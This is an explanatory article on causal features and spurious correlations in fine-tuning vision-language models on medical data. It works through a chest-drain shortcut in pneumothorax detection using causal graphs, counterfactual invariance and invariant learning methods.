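# Causal features and spurious correlations in fine-tuning vision-language models on domain data

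## Background on fine-tuning, shortcuts and interventions

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input. Some VLMs score how well an image and a text match, while others answer in text about the image. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. This is often domain data, meaning images and text from one field such as radiology, pathology or retail, usually collected at only a few places. Each hospital or shop has its own equipment and routines, which leave marks in the images. A model that scores well after fine-tuning may be relying on the relevant evidence or on something that merely occurs alongside it, and the score alone does not show which.

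### Models that match and models that answer

The best-known matching model is CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training). Its two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, turn images and sentences into lists of numbers (embeddings) in one shared space. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and moves those of other combinations apart. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this training in medicine. An image and a report from different patients count as a mismatch, even when both patients have the same disease and either report would suit either image. MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model studied in the paper, replaces the strict pairing with degrees of similarity taken from a medical vocabulary.

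A matching model becomes a classifier through a choice of sentences. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared each X-ray with two short texts, one made of "Chest" and the name of a disease, the other "Chest No Findings". If s₁ and s₀ are the two similarities, the probability of disease is

$$p = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_0}}$$

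This procedure does not specify which part of the image must produce the similarity. If most reports that mention a disease accompany images that show its treatment, the treatment alone may produce the similarity.

Answering models, such as the medical models LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, also have an image encoder, but it feeds a language model that writes a reply word by word. The wording of a question can reveal the answer, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the standard medical question sets overstates visual reasoning. Its remedy involves hard negatives, which are examples that closely resemble another example but have a different correct answer.

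### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning compares the model's outputs with the correct ones, computes a loss from the difference, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while partial fine-tuning adjusts only some. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze each original weight matrix and train only two much thinner matrices, whose product is added to the original.

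Lighter fine-tuning methods are not necessarily safer, since training a small number of weights can still change a model's behaviour a lot. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking among frozen, parameter-efficient, partial and full updating. They argue that training on the target domain can reorganise a model's features around the distinctions that help with the current labels, and weaken information needed for other sites or disease patterns.

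One case in the review concerns RETFound, a model for retinal images. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Partial fine-tuning reached 0.869 on one dataset, while a simple classifier on the unchanged features reached 0.933. On an external dataset, the figures were 0.595 and 0.799. These results come from a single configuration, and other studies in the review support the opposite conclusion. There are similar doubts about LLaVA-Med. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports that it did worse than general-purpose models on broader evaluations despite its gains on medical questions.

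### A collapsed lung and a chest drain

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung appears separated from the ribs. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is plainly visible on any X-ray taken while it is in place.

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays. Pneumothorax appears in 500 of them, and 450 of those also show a drain. Of the 500 X-rays without pneumothorax, 25 show a drain that was placed for another reason. One diagnostic rule is to predict pneumothorax whenever an X-ray shows a drain. Another is based on the lung edge and is right 88% of the time for every combination of pneumothorax and drain status.

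| Group | X-rays | Drain rule correct | Lung-edge rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 450 | 450 | 396 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 50 | 0 | 44 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 25 | 0 | 22 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 475 | 475 | 418 |
| All | 1,000 | 925 (92.5%) | 880 (88%) |

Training that minimises average error on these X-rays favours the drain rule. On a balanced set of patients without drains, half of them with a collapsed lung, the drain rule always predicts "no pneumothorax" and scores 50%, while the lung-edge rule still scores 88%. The change from the first set of patients to the second is a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst, reveals the problem without new patients. It is 0% for the drain rule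 and 88% for the lung-edge rule.

A real model can use both cues. If it combines them optimally, it outputs the probability of pneumothorax given both, which can be calculated from the counts in the table.

| | Lung edge reads as collapsed | Lung edge reads as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 99.2% (396 of 399) | 71.1% (54 of 76) |
| No drain | 43.6% (44 of 101) | 1.4% (6 of 424) |

With a cut-off at 50%, this combined model gives the same diagnoses as the drain rule. The lung edge changes the score, sometimes by a lot, but never the diagnosis. So even ideal training on these data, with both cues available, produces a model that fails in the same way on patients without drains.

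In this example, the lung edge is the causal feature, meaning image content tied to the label by a mechanism that is assumed, in the causal graph (a diagram of what affects what), to persist where the model is used. The link between the drain and the label is a spurious correlation, an association in the data that is not expected to hold where the model is used. It becomes a shortcut if the model relies on it for its answers. A spurious correlation is not necessarily accidental, and this one exists because doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs. However, it doesn't help the model identify a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

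The original case is documented in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined an image-only network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. Labelling the whole test set for drains then showed that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worse on the patients who matter most, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in CheXpert, another large collection, with AUROCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The drain remains a standard test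 case, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of the positive cases have a drain.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In the example, arrows run from pneumothorax to the lung edge and to the drain, from the lung edge and the drain to the image, and from the image to the model's output. The label, pneumothorax, comes before the image features that reveal it, so the model predicts a cause from its effects, which matters when deciding which features count as causal. Missing arrows are also assumptions. This graph has no arrow from the drain to the lung edge, which is a simplification because a working drain lets the lung re-expand over the following hours.

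A confounder is a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlate without either affecting the other. Pneumothorax is a confounder of the drain and the lung edge. Patients with drains show a detached lung edge far more often than patients without, although neither feature affects the other in the graph.

Causal graphs make the difference between observing and intervening precise. P(Y|X=x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y|do(X=x)) is the probability of Y when something from outside sets X to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Setting X from outside in this way is called an intervention, and it need not be a human act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, any suitably exogenous process will do, meaning one whose own causes lie outside the system under study.

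In the invented data, 450 of the 475 patients with a drain have pneumothorax, so P(pneumothorax|drain) is 94.7%. Suppose someone puts a drain into all 1,000 patients and immediately takes the X-rays. Whether a patient has a drain no longer depends on the disease, and 500 patients have pneumothorax as before, so P(pneumothorax|do(drain)) is 50%.

The counts alone could not have produced that second figure. They would be identical in a world where drains caused lungs to collapse and nothing else connected the two, and in that world P(pneumothorax|do(drain)) would be 94.7%. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, puts the point generally: no quantity of passive observation yields the effect of an intervention unless causal assumptions come with it. With a graph in hand, though, observations can sometimes suffice. If Z is the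 only confounder of X and Y and somebody has measured it, then

$$P(Y|do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y|X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then weights each result by how common that value is in the whole population rather than among the cases with X=x.

The formula also applies to a model's output. The combined model gives an average score of 94.7% to X-rays with a drain and 9.5% to those without, a difference of 85 percentage points. Part of that difference comes from the lung edge, which also differs between the two groups. Taking pneumothorax as Z removes that part and leaves about 63 points as the effect of the drain itself.

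### One edited image and the average of many

Somebody with access to the model can edit the X-rays instead of using the formula. For example, one image with a drain and a detached lung edge scores 99.2%, and erasing the drain lowers the score to 43.6%. The second score is what the model would have output for this patient's image had the drain been absent and all else the same. Pearl writes such a quantity as P(y_x|x',y'), the probability that Y would have been y under X=x, given that X was in fact x' and Y was y'. He places it at the highest of three levels, above association, P(y|x), and intervention, P(y|do(x)). A third-level model is enough to answer questions at the two lower levels, but a lower-level model is not enough to answer questions at the third.

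An edit is counterfactual when it is conditioned on what actually happened. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) describes a counterfactual as an intervention on a given instance, and *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists three steps for computing one. Abduction infers the background factors behind the case at hand, which for an X-ray would include the patient's build, posture and exposure. Action sets the chosen variable to its new value. Prediction works out the consequences with the background factors held fixed. The resulting counterfactual input is a version of a given image or text in which one thing has changed and the rest is as it would have been. An image generator may not produce such a version, which is why researchers use placebo edits. These use the same tool but leave the content unchanged, so any change in the score is an effect of the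 editing itself.

Averaging over many images leads back to the level of interventions. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C, present or absent, on a classifier f as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = E[f(I)\,|\,do(C=1)] - E[f(I)\,|\,do(C=0)]$$

where I is the image and E the average over the process that generates images. If exact edits are available, this is the mean difference in output between the two versions of each image, with the concept and without it. *CEBaB* (2022) gives the one-case version its own name, the individual causal concept effect.

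In the example, the drain's effect on an individual X-ray is 56 points where the lung edge appears collapsed (99.2 against 43.6) and 70 points where it appears normal (71.1 against 1.4). Half of the 1,000 X-rays fall into each group, so the average effect is 63 points, which matches the result from the adjustment formula. To get this average, the edits must add drains as well as remove them, and the images must represent the population in question. Erasing drains only from the 475 X-rays that have one would give 58 points, which is the effect among treated patients.

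### Correlation, readable information and reliance

In their account of shortcut learning, Phuntsho and colleagues distinguish three easily confused findings about a drain: that drains and labels correlate in the dataset, that the model's features contain information about drains, and that the model's answer depends on drains. Each of the first two has been shown to be possible without the third.

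A network can ignore a feature that correlates with the label, as Goyal and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough training data, the network gave the same answer when they flipped a bar's colour, so colour had no effect. An explanation method based on correlation nevertheless gave colour the highest possible importance. This result does not show that a network would ignore spurious cues in X-rays. The orientation of a bar determined its label perfectly, so the network could gain nothing by using colour. In the X-ray example, the lung edge is right only 88% of the time, so a spurious cue could still help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that training tends towards the simpler solution when causal and spurious cues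 are both present.

Researchers find out what information the features contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. Sourget and colleagues could predict patients' sex from the image embeddings of all six chest X-ray models they tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.98. They note that this does not show that the models use sex as a shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations can retain information from earlier processing that later computations do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found such information in language models, whose sentence representations encoded linguistic properties that the task did not need.

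Showing that a model relies on a property requires changing either the input, as above, or the features. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures the effect on main-task performance. Phuntsho and colleagues cite a comparable result for UNI, a model for pathology slides. After a projection that suppressed hospital information, the AUROC for identifying the source hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease classifier evidently did not need most of the hospital information in the features.

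Much of the evidence on drains in VLMs is indirect because it compares different groups of patients. Five of the six models in the study by Sourget and colleagues did better on pneumothorax with drains than without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision–recall measure adjusted for the rarity of the disease. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at pneumothorax on another test set. But patients without a drain may also have smaller collapses that are harder to see, which would produce a gap even in a model that ignored drains. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) partly addresses this objection by looking only at small pneumothoraces. Most models classified these well when the image showed a drain, but when it didn't, simple classifiers on the models' features did no better than guessing. The models were poor at outlining the collapsed area in both groups,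 so their success with drains is unlikely to have come from a better view of the collapse.

A small gap in AUROC between X-rays with and without drains does not prove that a model ignores drains. Pedersen and colleagues trained probes on MedCLIP's frozen image encoder and measured an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Their drain labels for healthy lungs came from an automatic classifier, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain that the labels had missed. Each of their groups also pairs diseased and healthy X-rays with the same drain status, so if a model adds the same amount to the score of every X-ray with a drain, the AUROC within each group does not change. The combined model in the invented example relies heavily on drains, yet its AUROC in this kind of comparison is 0.88 in both groups. When the diseased cases in each group are compared with all the healthy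 ones, the same model's AUROC is 0.99 with drains and 0.84 without.

### Causes in the world and causes of the output

A single causal graph can represent both how the world produces data and how a model responds to it. For example, it can include the effect of a collapsed lung on whether a patient has a drain, and the effect of a drain in the image on whether a model outputs "pneumothorax". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) draws such a graph for restaurant reviews, in which food, service, noise and ambiance affect the text of a review and the text affects a network's predicted star rating. Goyal and colleagues draw one for images, with thin arrows from the concepts to the image and a thick arrow from the image to the output. The thick arrow represents a mechanism that is fully available, since anyone with the model can run it on any image. The thin arrows represent the natural process that produces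 images, which nobody has full access to.

Editing inputs is therefore a direct way to test what affects the model's output. If erasing the drain from an X-ray changes the output, then those pixels affect it, and this conclusion requires no medical theory. The experiment can't be used to learn about the disease, because a model trained on the invented data would respond to drains the same way whether a hospital's drains treated pneumothorax or caused it.

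People often want to know what the model's output for a chest X-ray would have been if the doctors had not inserted the drain. Answering this takes assumptions about the world, because the doctors' decision affects more than whether a tube appears in the image. Without the drain, the lung might have collapsed further by the time of the X-ray, or the patient might have sat upright at a fixed machine instead of lying in bed. Erasing only the tube answers the question if there are no such side effects. Otherwise, the editor has to know what they are and paint them in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes a causal model as something that predicts the effects of interventions and settles counterfactual claims. Every choice of what to hold fixed in an edit relies on some model of that kind, however informal.

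### Four claims about a fine-tuned model

People who call a model causal, or say it has learned the causal features, are making one or more of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

*Sensitivity* is the claim that the model's answer changes when the causal feature changes. In the example, closing the gap between lung and ribs in an X-ray, while leaving the drain in place, would change the answer from "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax".

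*Invariance* is the claim that the answer ignores the spurious feature. Adding or erasing a drain would leave the diagnosis as it was.

*Mediation* is the claim that the causal feature affects the model's answer through an internal variable. If this holds for diagnosing a collapsed lung, some internal variable tracks the lung edge, and setting it to its value for a healthy lung would change the diagnosis even though the image still showed a collapse.

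The claim of *causal knowledge* is that the model can predict the effects of interventions in the domain. For example, such a model would predict that removing a chest drain would not cure the patient and might let the lung collapse again.

No claim in this list guarantees the next. A model that answers "no pneumothorax" to every X-ray is invariant to drains but useless. The first two claims can also depend on whether one measures the score or the diagnosis. In a patient without a drain, the lung edge raises the combined model's score from 1.4% to 43.6% but does not change its diagnosis. Sensitivity to the lung edge also does not show how the model computes its answer internally, which is the subject of mediation. And a correct sentence about drains may come from medical text that the language model was trained on before it was trained on any X-rays, even if the system's diagnoses still depend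 on the drain.

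## Deciding which image features should count as causal

Before anyone can test whether a model is sensitive to the causal feature and invariant to the spurious one, somebody has to decide which feature is which. An experiment can show that erasing a drain lowers a score by 56 points, but whether that is a defect depends on where people will use the model and which regularities will still hold there. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. This definition requires the analyst's judgment, which no statistic can replace. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, argues that generalising beyond the training distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task,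 since arbitrary test data could be unrelated to anything in training.

### A graph with three features

Some images in the X-ray example also contain a hospital marker. Patients in intensive care often can't get up, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, which prints a word such as "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. Suppose that collapsed lungs are more common in intensive care than elsewhere in the hospital.

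The example's graph already has arrows from pneumothorax to the lung edge and to the drain. Including the type of ward adds two more arrows, from the type of ward to pneumothorax and to the marker. No arrow connects pneumothorax and the marker, so they correlate only through the type of ward, which is a confounder.

| Feature | Why it accompanies pneumothorax | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
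| Lung edge | Air separates the lung from the chest wall | Very little, if the imaging stays similar |
| Drain | Doctors insert it as treatment | Taking the X-ray before treatment |
| Hospital marker | The ward affects both | Using portable machines on other wards |

The lung edge and the drain are both effects of the disease, so they have the same position in this graph, and the arrows alone can't show which one to trust. Choosing between them requires a further claim about which arrows will keep their strength where the model is used. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) make such a claim explicit in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*. They divide the content of an image into core factors, which determine the label, and non-core factors, which merely correlate with the core ones. They assume that core factors produce the label in the same way everywhere, while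 their correlation with non-core factors can change from place to place. In one of their examples, a skin-lesion classifier associated rulers with cancer because the training images with rulers more often showed malignant lesions.

### Predicting a cause from its effects

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) distinguishes predicting an effect from its cause, the causal direction, from predicting a cause from its effect, the anticausal direction. Much of image recognition is anticausal. In an example from *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018), a writer's intention to write a certain digit causes the movements that produce it on paper, and a classifier must infer the intention from the digit. Diagnosis from an X-ray is also anticausal, because a collapsed lung causes the detached lung edge seen in the image. A "causal feature" here is therefore an effect of what the label describes,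 not literally a cause of it.

The direction of causation affects which probabilities are stable. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* assumes that the mechanism, P(effect|cause), is independent of how common the cause is. The reverse probability, P(cause|effect), depends on both. In the invented hospital, half the patients have pneumothorax, and a patient whose lung edge looks collapsed on an X-ray has an 88% chance of having it. At a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the same finding would mean only a 45% chance. Lungs and X-rays work the same way in both places, so a collapsed lung would still have an 88% chance of looking collapsed. The drain lacks even this kind of stability, because 90% of pneumothorax patients in the invented hospital have one and no untreated patients do.

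The label in a dataset is often somebody's reading of the image rather than the disease itself. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) includes both in one graph, where the true label influences the object in the picture, the object has certain causal features, and a human annotator uses those features to assign the recorded label. This reconciles the two causal directions, since the features are effects of the true label and causes of the recorded one. However, a feature that causes the recorded label can still be misleading. For example, a radiologist who sees a drain on a chest X-ray may write "pneumothorax" in the report even if the lung has already re-expanded. The drain then causes the recorded label but is a bad guide for diagnosing untreated patients.

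### Counterfactual invariance

Once an analyst has named something that shouldn't matter, the requirement that a model ignore it can be made exact. Let X be the input, Z the unwanted aspect, and X(z) the input that would have resulted if somebody had set Z to z and left all else fixed. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

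apart from exceptions with probability zero. If Z is the hospital marker, then every patient must get the same output with and without it.

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each X-ray, so nobody can use it to check this equation directly. But the equation implies conditions that a dataset can violate. Which condition applies depends on the direction of prediction and on why Z correlates with the label Y. They can correlate because of confounding or because of selection, where Y and Z both affect which cases enter the dataset, as when a collection of film reviews includes only films with at least 100 reviews. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

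| Direction | Source of the correlation | Implied condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Confounding or selection | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| Causal | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | Selection only, and purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

"Purely spurious" means that, among cases with the same Z, the part of the input that Z does not affect contains everything useful for predicting Y. Predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful is an example of the causal direction, because readers vote after reading the text.

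The first row covers the hospital marker. The same condition applies to the drain, even though the disease affects whether a patient has one, because the disease is the only connection between the drain and the lung edge in the graph. The lung-edge rule satisfies this condition, since it is right 88% of the time in every group. However, it violates the condition in the second row, which requires independence without regard to the label, because it reports pneumothorax for 84% of X-rays with a drain and 19% of those without. Patients with drains do have the disease more often, so enforcing the second condition would penalise the right rule.

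Veitch and colleagues found a comparable effect when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to tell from a review whether a product was clothing, an anticausal task. They selected data in which product category correlated with sentiment, then tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Penalising dependence on sentiment within each category made predictions more stable under the swaps, while penalising overall dependence made them less stable. The experiment used text and an artificially strengthened correlation, but it shows that assuming the wrong causal direction can make predictions less stable.

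### Why passing the condition is not enough

Counterfactual invariance concerns individual images, whereas the conditions compare groups. Suppose a model misses 12% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 12% of those without, so the data satisfy the condition. If the model misses the same kinds of patient in both groups, erasing the drain would change no diagnosis. If it misses entirely different kinds, adding or erasing the drain would change the diagnosis for 24% of patients with the disease.

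Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, derive this range for variables with two values. They also prove that independence conditions alone don't limit how often a change in Z would change the output. A model that detects half of the cases in each group could reverse every diagnosis when the drain disappears. Passing is therefore better evidence of invariance when the model is accurate than when it is poor. Among discrete causal models that satisfy the conditions, those with exact invariance have measure zero, so a random draw would practically never produce one. The result doesn't rule out a model that is invariant for all but a few patients, which would be good enough for most purposes.

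Veitch and colleagues also warn that the training data may lack some values of Z, such as a new type of drain, and that the graph may omit a common cause of Z and the input.

An omitted common cause can also make a good model fail. If doctors insert drains mainly for large collapses, diseased patients with drains will have more obvious lung edges, and a model that reads only the lung edge will give them higher scores. In Fawkes and Evans's correction, the independence holds among cases that are alike on every variable needed to remove the confounding between Z and the output. Here that means comparing patients with the same diagnosis and a similar size of collapse, which requires measurements of collapse size.

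### What several hospitals can add

Data from several hospitals contain variation that a single hospital can't provide. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) summarises invariant causal prediction as assuming that the causal structure is the same in all environments while other aspects of the data vary. The method therefore looks for features S for which P(Y|S) is the same in every environment.

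At a hypothetical second hospital, half the patients again have pneumothorax, but only 10% of those with the condition have a drain because most arrive untreated. If 5% of the other patients have a drain, as in the first hospital, the chance of pneumothorax given a drain falls from 95% to 67%. The chance given a collapsed-looking lung edge stays at 88%, so the method would correctly reject the drain and keep the lung edge.

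This presupposes that somebody has recorded drains and lung edges as variables. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant for inputs such as images, where the relevant variables are mixed together in the pixels. It learns a representation Φ(X) for which a single classifier w is optimal in every environment. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, a common version minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \,\lVert \nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi) \rVert \right]$$

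The second term is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the classifier w. It is zero when no small change to w would reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets how much the term counts relative to accuracy.

Both methods depend on spurious correlations differing between environments. Two hospitals with the same treatment routine would show the same relation between drains and pneumothorax, so drains would pass as causal. Salaudeen and Koyejo cite earlier work in which IRM could retain spurious features unless there were more environments than such features. This is a serious limitation for domain data, which usually come from a few places, while X-rays can have several spurious features, such as drains, markers, monitoring leads and differences in exposure. Salaudeen and Koyejo also show that a representation containing only some of the causal features can pass the invariance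 test and later fail in a new environment where the missing features differ.

The method can also reject a good feature. If the second hospital were the clinic where one patient in ten has pneumothorax, P(pneumothorax|lung edge) would fall from 88% to 45%, and the method would reject the lung edge. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) constructs a similar case for health records. At one hospital 30% of patients have sepsis, at another 70% do, and an imperfect algorithm flags likely cases. Sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, but mortality among flagged patients is 68% at the first and 77% at the second, because a larger share of the second hospital's flags are correct. Exactly the same data would arise if the flag were perfect and the hospitals differed in how patients fare, so more records of the same kind would never settle which explanation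 is right.

Comparing features among patients with the same label avoids the effect of disease prevalence, since P(lung edge|pneumothorax) doesn't depend on how common the disease is, but Mahajan and colleagues show that this can also fail. In their counterexample, a stable quantity determines the label, and one of the model's inputs is that quantity plus an offset that differs between environments. The quantity's distribution also differs between the two training environments in a way that exactly cancels the offsets, so this input has the same distribution within each class in both. A classifier based on it is 100% accurate in training, but in a third environment with no offset, its accuracy is 62.5% and it recognises only a quarter of the positive cases. The model could use a second input to subtract the offset, which would give perfect accuracy in every environment, but the resulting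 feature would fail the same-label comparison.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Whether an association would survive a change in treatment practice is a question about an intervention, but a collection of X-rays and reports contains only observations, which are one level lower in Pearl's hierarchy. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that in almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at a higher level open. In this result, the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost every" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For the step from observation to intervention there are no exceptions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states.

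One of their examples has only two variables, treatment and recovery. Half the patients receive the treatment, half recover, and the two are statistically independent. Two different situations could produce these same records. The treatment may do nothing, in which case giving it to everyone would leave recovery at 50%. Or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only with the treatment, none of whom happens to receive it, in which case treating everyone would raise recovery to 75%.

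Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns data without causal assumptions, so it is not a general impossibility result. For the X-ray example, it means that the fine-tuning data alone can't justify calling the lung edge causal and the drain spurious.

### Context, typical features and patient attributes

Some context is legitimate evidence. A radiologist who notices the marker can infer that the patient is in intensive care, and may reasonably look harder for a collapsed lung. A model that does the same will be more accurate at that hospital. But relying on the marker can cause errors if the hospital begins to use portable machines on every ward, or if the doctor already knows the ward and counts the same evidence twice. One solution is to have the model assess the lung alone and let each hospital combine the result with its own disease rate.

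Requiring invariance can also discard useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance, because it must exclude any content that Z affects, even content that helps prediction in every domain. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a predictor invariant to sentiment can't use the extra detail.

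The drain raises the same problem. If Z is the decision to insert a drain, changing Z also changes the lung, because a working drain re-expands it, so a model invariant to that decision would have to ignore the lung edge. If Z is only the visible tube, the model can ignore the tube and still use the lung edge. "Invariant to drains" is therefore too vague, and the analyst has to specify the intervention. Whether the model should use the drain also depends on the model's purpose. A drain is good evidence for counting past pneumothorax cases in an archive but misleading for finding untreated patients.

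Other features are usual for a class but not part of its definition. Taxis in New York are typically yellow because of the city's rules, so colour is a useful clue there. It is a poor clue in London, where many taxis are black and a yellow car is probably something else. Such a feature fits poorly into a strict division between core and non-core factors. A more sensible approach is to let colour raise the score, but require the model to recognise a black taxi by its sign and not mistake every yellow car for a taxi. Even the lung edge is only typical of pneumothorax, since air can collect at the front of the chest when a patient lies flat, leaving no visible edge at the side.

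Patient attributes such as age and sex are harder still, because they affect the whole image. Fawkes and Evans prove that if every input variable depends on Z, then in almost all discrete causal models the only counterfactually invariant predictors are constant. A model that had to give a patient the same score as a man and as a woman, with all the bodily differences that would follow, could hardly use the X-ray at all. In the anticausal case, a weaker and more practical requirement is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which fairness researchers call equalised odds. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means the model detects the disease equally often in men and women who have it, and raises false alarms equally often in those who don't. The model may still use sex to interpret the lung edge, which could be necessary if the same collapse looks different in men and women.

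### Expert judgement and learned invariance

The case for relying on experts is strongest when all the available hospitals follow the same practice. A radiologist knows that chest drains are inserted after diagnosis and that untreated patients are the ones to find, even if no dataset contains enough of them. Writing down the causal graph also lets others criticize it. Another radiologist can object that the size of the lung collapse affects who gets a drain, and the analyst can add the arrow.

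Experts can list only the features they can name, but a model may respond to a scanner's noise pattern that no radiologist has noticed. Experts may also disagree or misjudge how treatment works elsewhere. Learned invariance needs only a record of which hospital each image came from, so it can suppress cues that nobody has described. The approach of Veitch and colleagues falls between these two. They consider it hopeless to list every relevant property of a text, and ask the analyst only to specify Z, measure it, and give the causal structure linking it to the label.

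The counterexamples suggest that experts should propose the graph and that data from several hospitals should serve mainly to challenge it. Shahin and colleagues similarly conclude that agreement across hospitals cannot establish a shared biological mechanism, but that disagreement can refute it when combined with explicit assumptions about the measurements. They also show that better measurements can sometimes settle questions that data from more hospitals cannot. In their simplest setting, two tests with independent errors are enough if hospitals with different disease rates give both tests to every patient. For pneumothorax, this might mean giving everyone an X-ray and an ultrasound scan, including patients whom no doctor suspected of having it.

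In the example, the graph predicts that lungs with a pneumothorax will look collapsed equally often at every hospital, even if the use of drains and the disease rate vary. If the frequency differs, the reason may be the size of the collapses, the quality of the imaging machines, or how the hospitals apply the label. Finding out which requires asking how each hospital selects, images and labels its patients.

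## Finding the spurious correlations a fine-tuned model has learned

A causal graph does not show which features a particular model uses, and the model may not share the shortcuts found in other models. Classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, can be poor at identifying the hair colour of blond men because the training data contain few of them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP did not have this weakness. Analysts therefore have to search each model for its own shortcuts.

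### Accuracy with and without an attribute

Yang and colleagues begin with a long list of object names from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and remove the names that are also classes in the data. OWL-ViT, a detector that can search for any object by name, then records which images contain which objects. For a dataset D and an attribute s, which is present (1) or absent (0), they compute the gap

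$$\delta(D,s) = acc(D|s=1) - acc(D|s=0)$$

An attribute's accuracy gap is the model's accuracy on images with the attribute minus its accuracy on images without it. The gap is calculated separately for each class and used to rank the attributes, and an expert then decides which of the top attributes are spurious.

The counts from the X-ray example give these gaps, in percentage points:

| Attribute and X-rays compared | Drain rule | Lung-edge rule |
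|---|---|---|
| Drain, pneumothorax only | +100 | 0 |
| Drain, no pneumothorax only | −100 | 0 |
| Drain, all X-rays together | +4 | 0 |
| Collapsed-looking lung edge, pneumothorax only | 0 | +100 |

When the classes are pooled, the drain rule's gap almost disappears even though the rule depends entirely on drains, because drains help it with one class and mislead it on the other. The combined model uses both cues but has the same gaps as the drain rule, because it gives the same diagnoses.

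The table also shows why the method needs an expert. The gap for the lung edge in the good model is as large as the gap for the drain in the bad one. A large gap means that accuracy varies with an attribute, which one would expect for a causal feature too. For instance, Yang and colleagues consider the yellow colour of taxis a healthy attribute even if a model relies on it too much.

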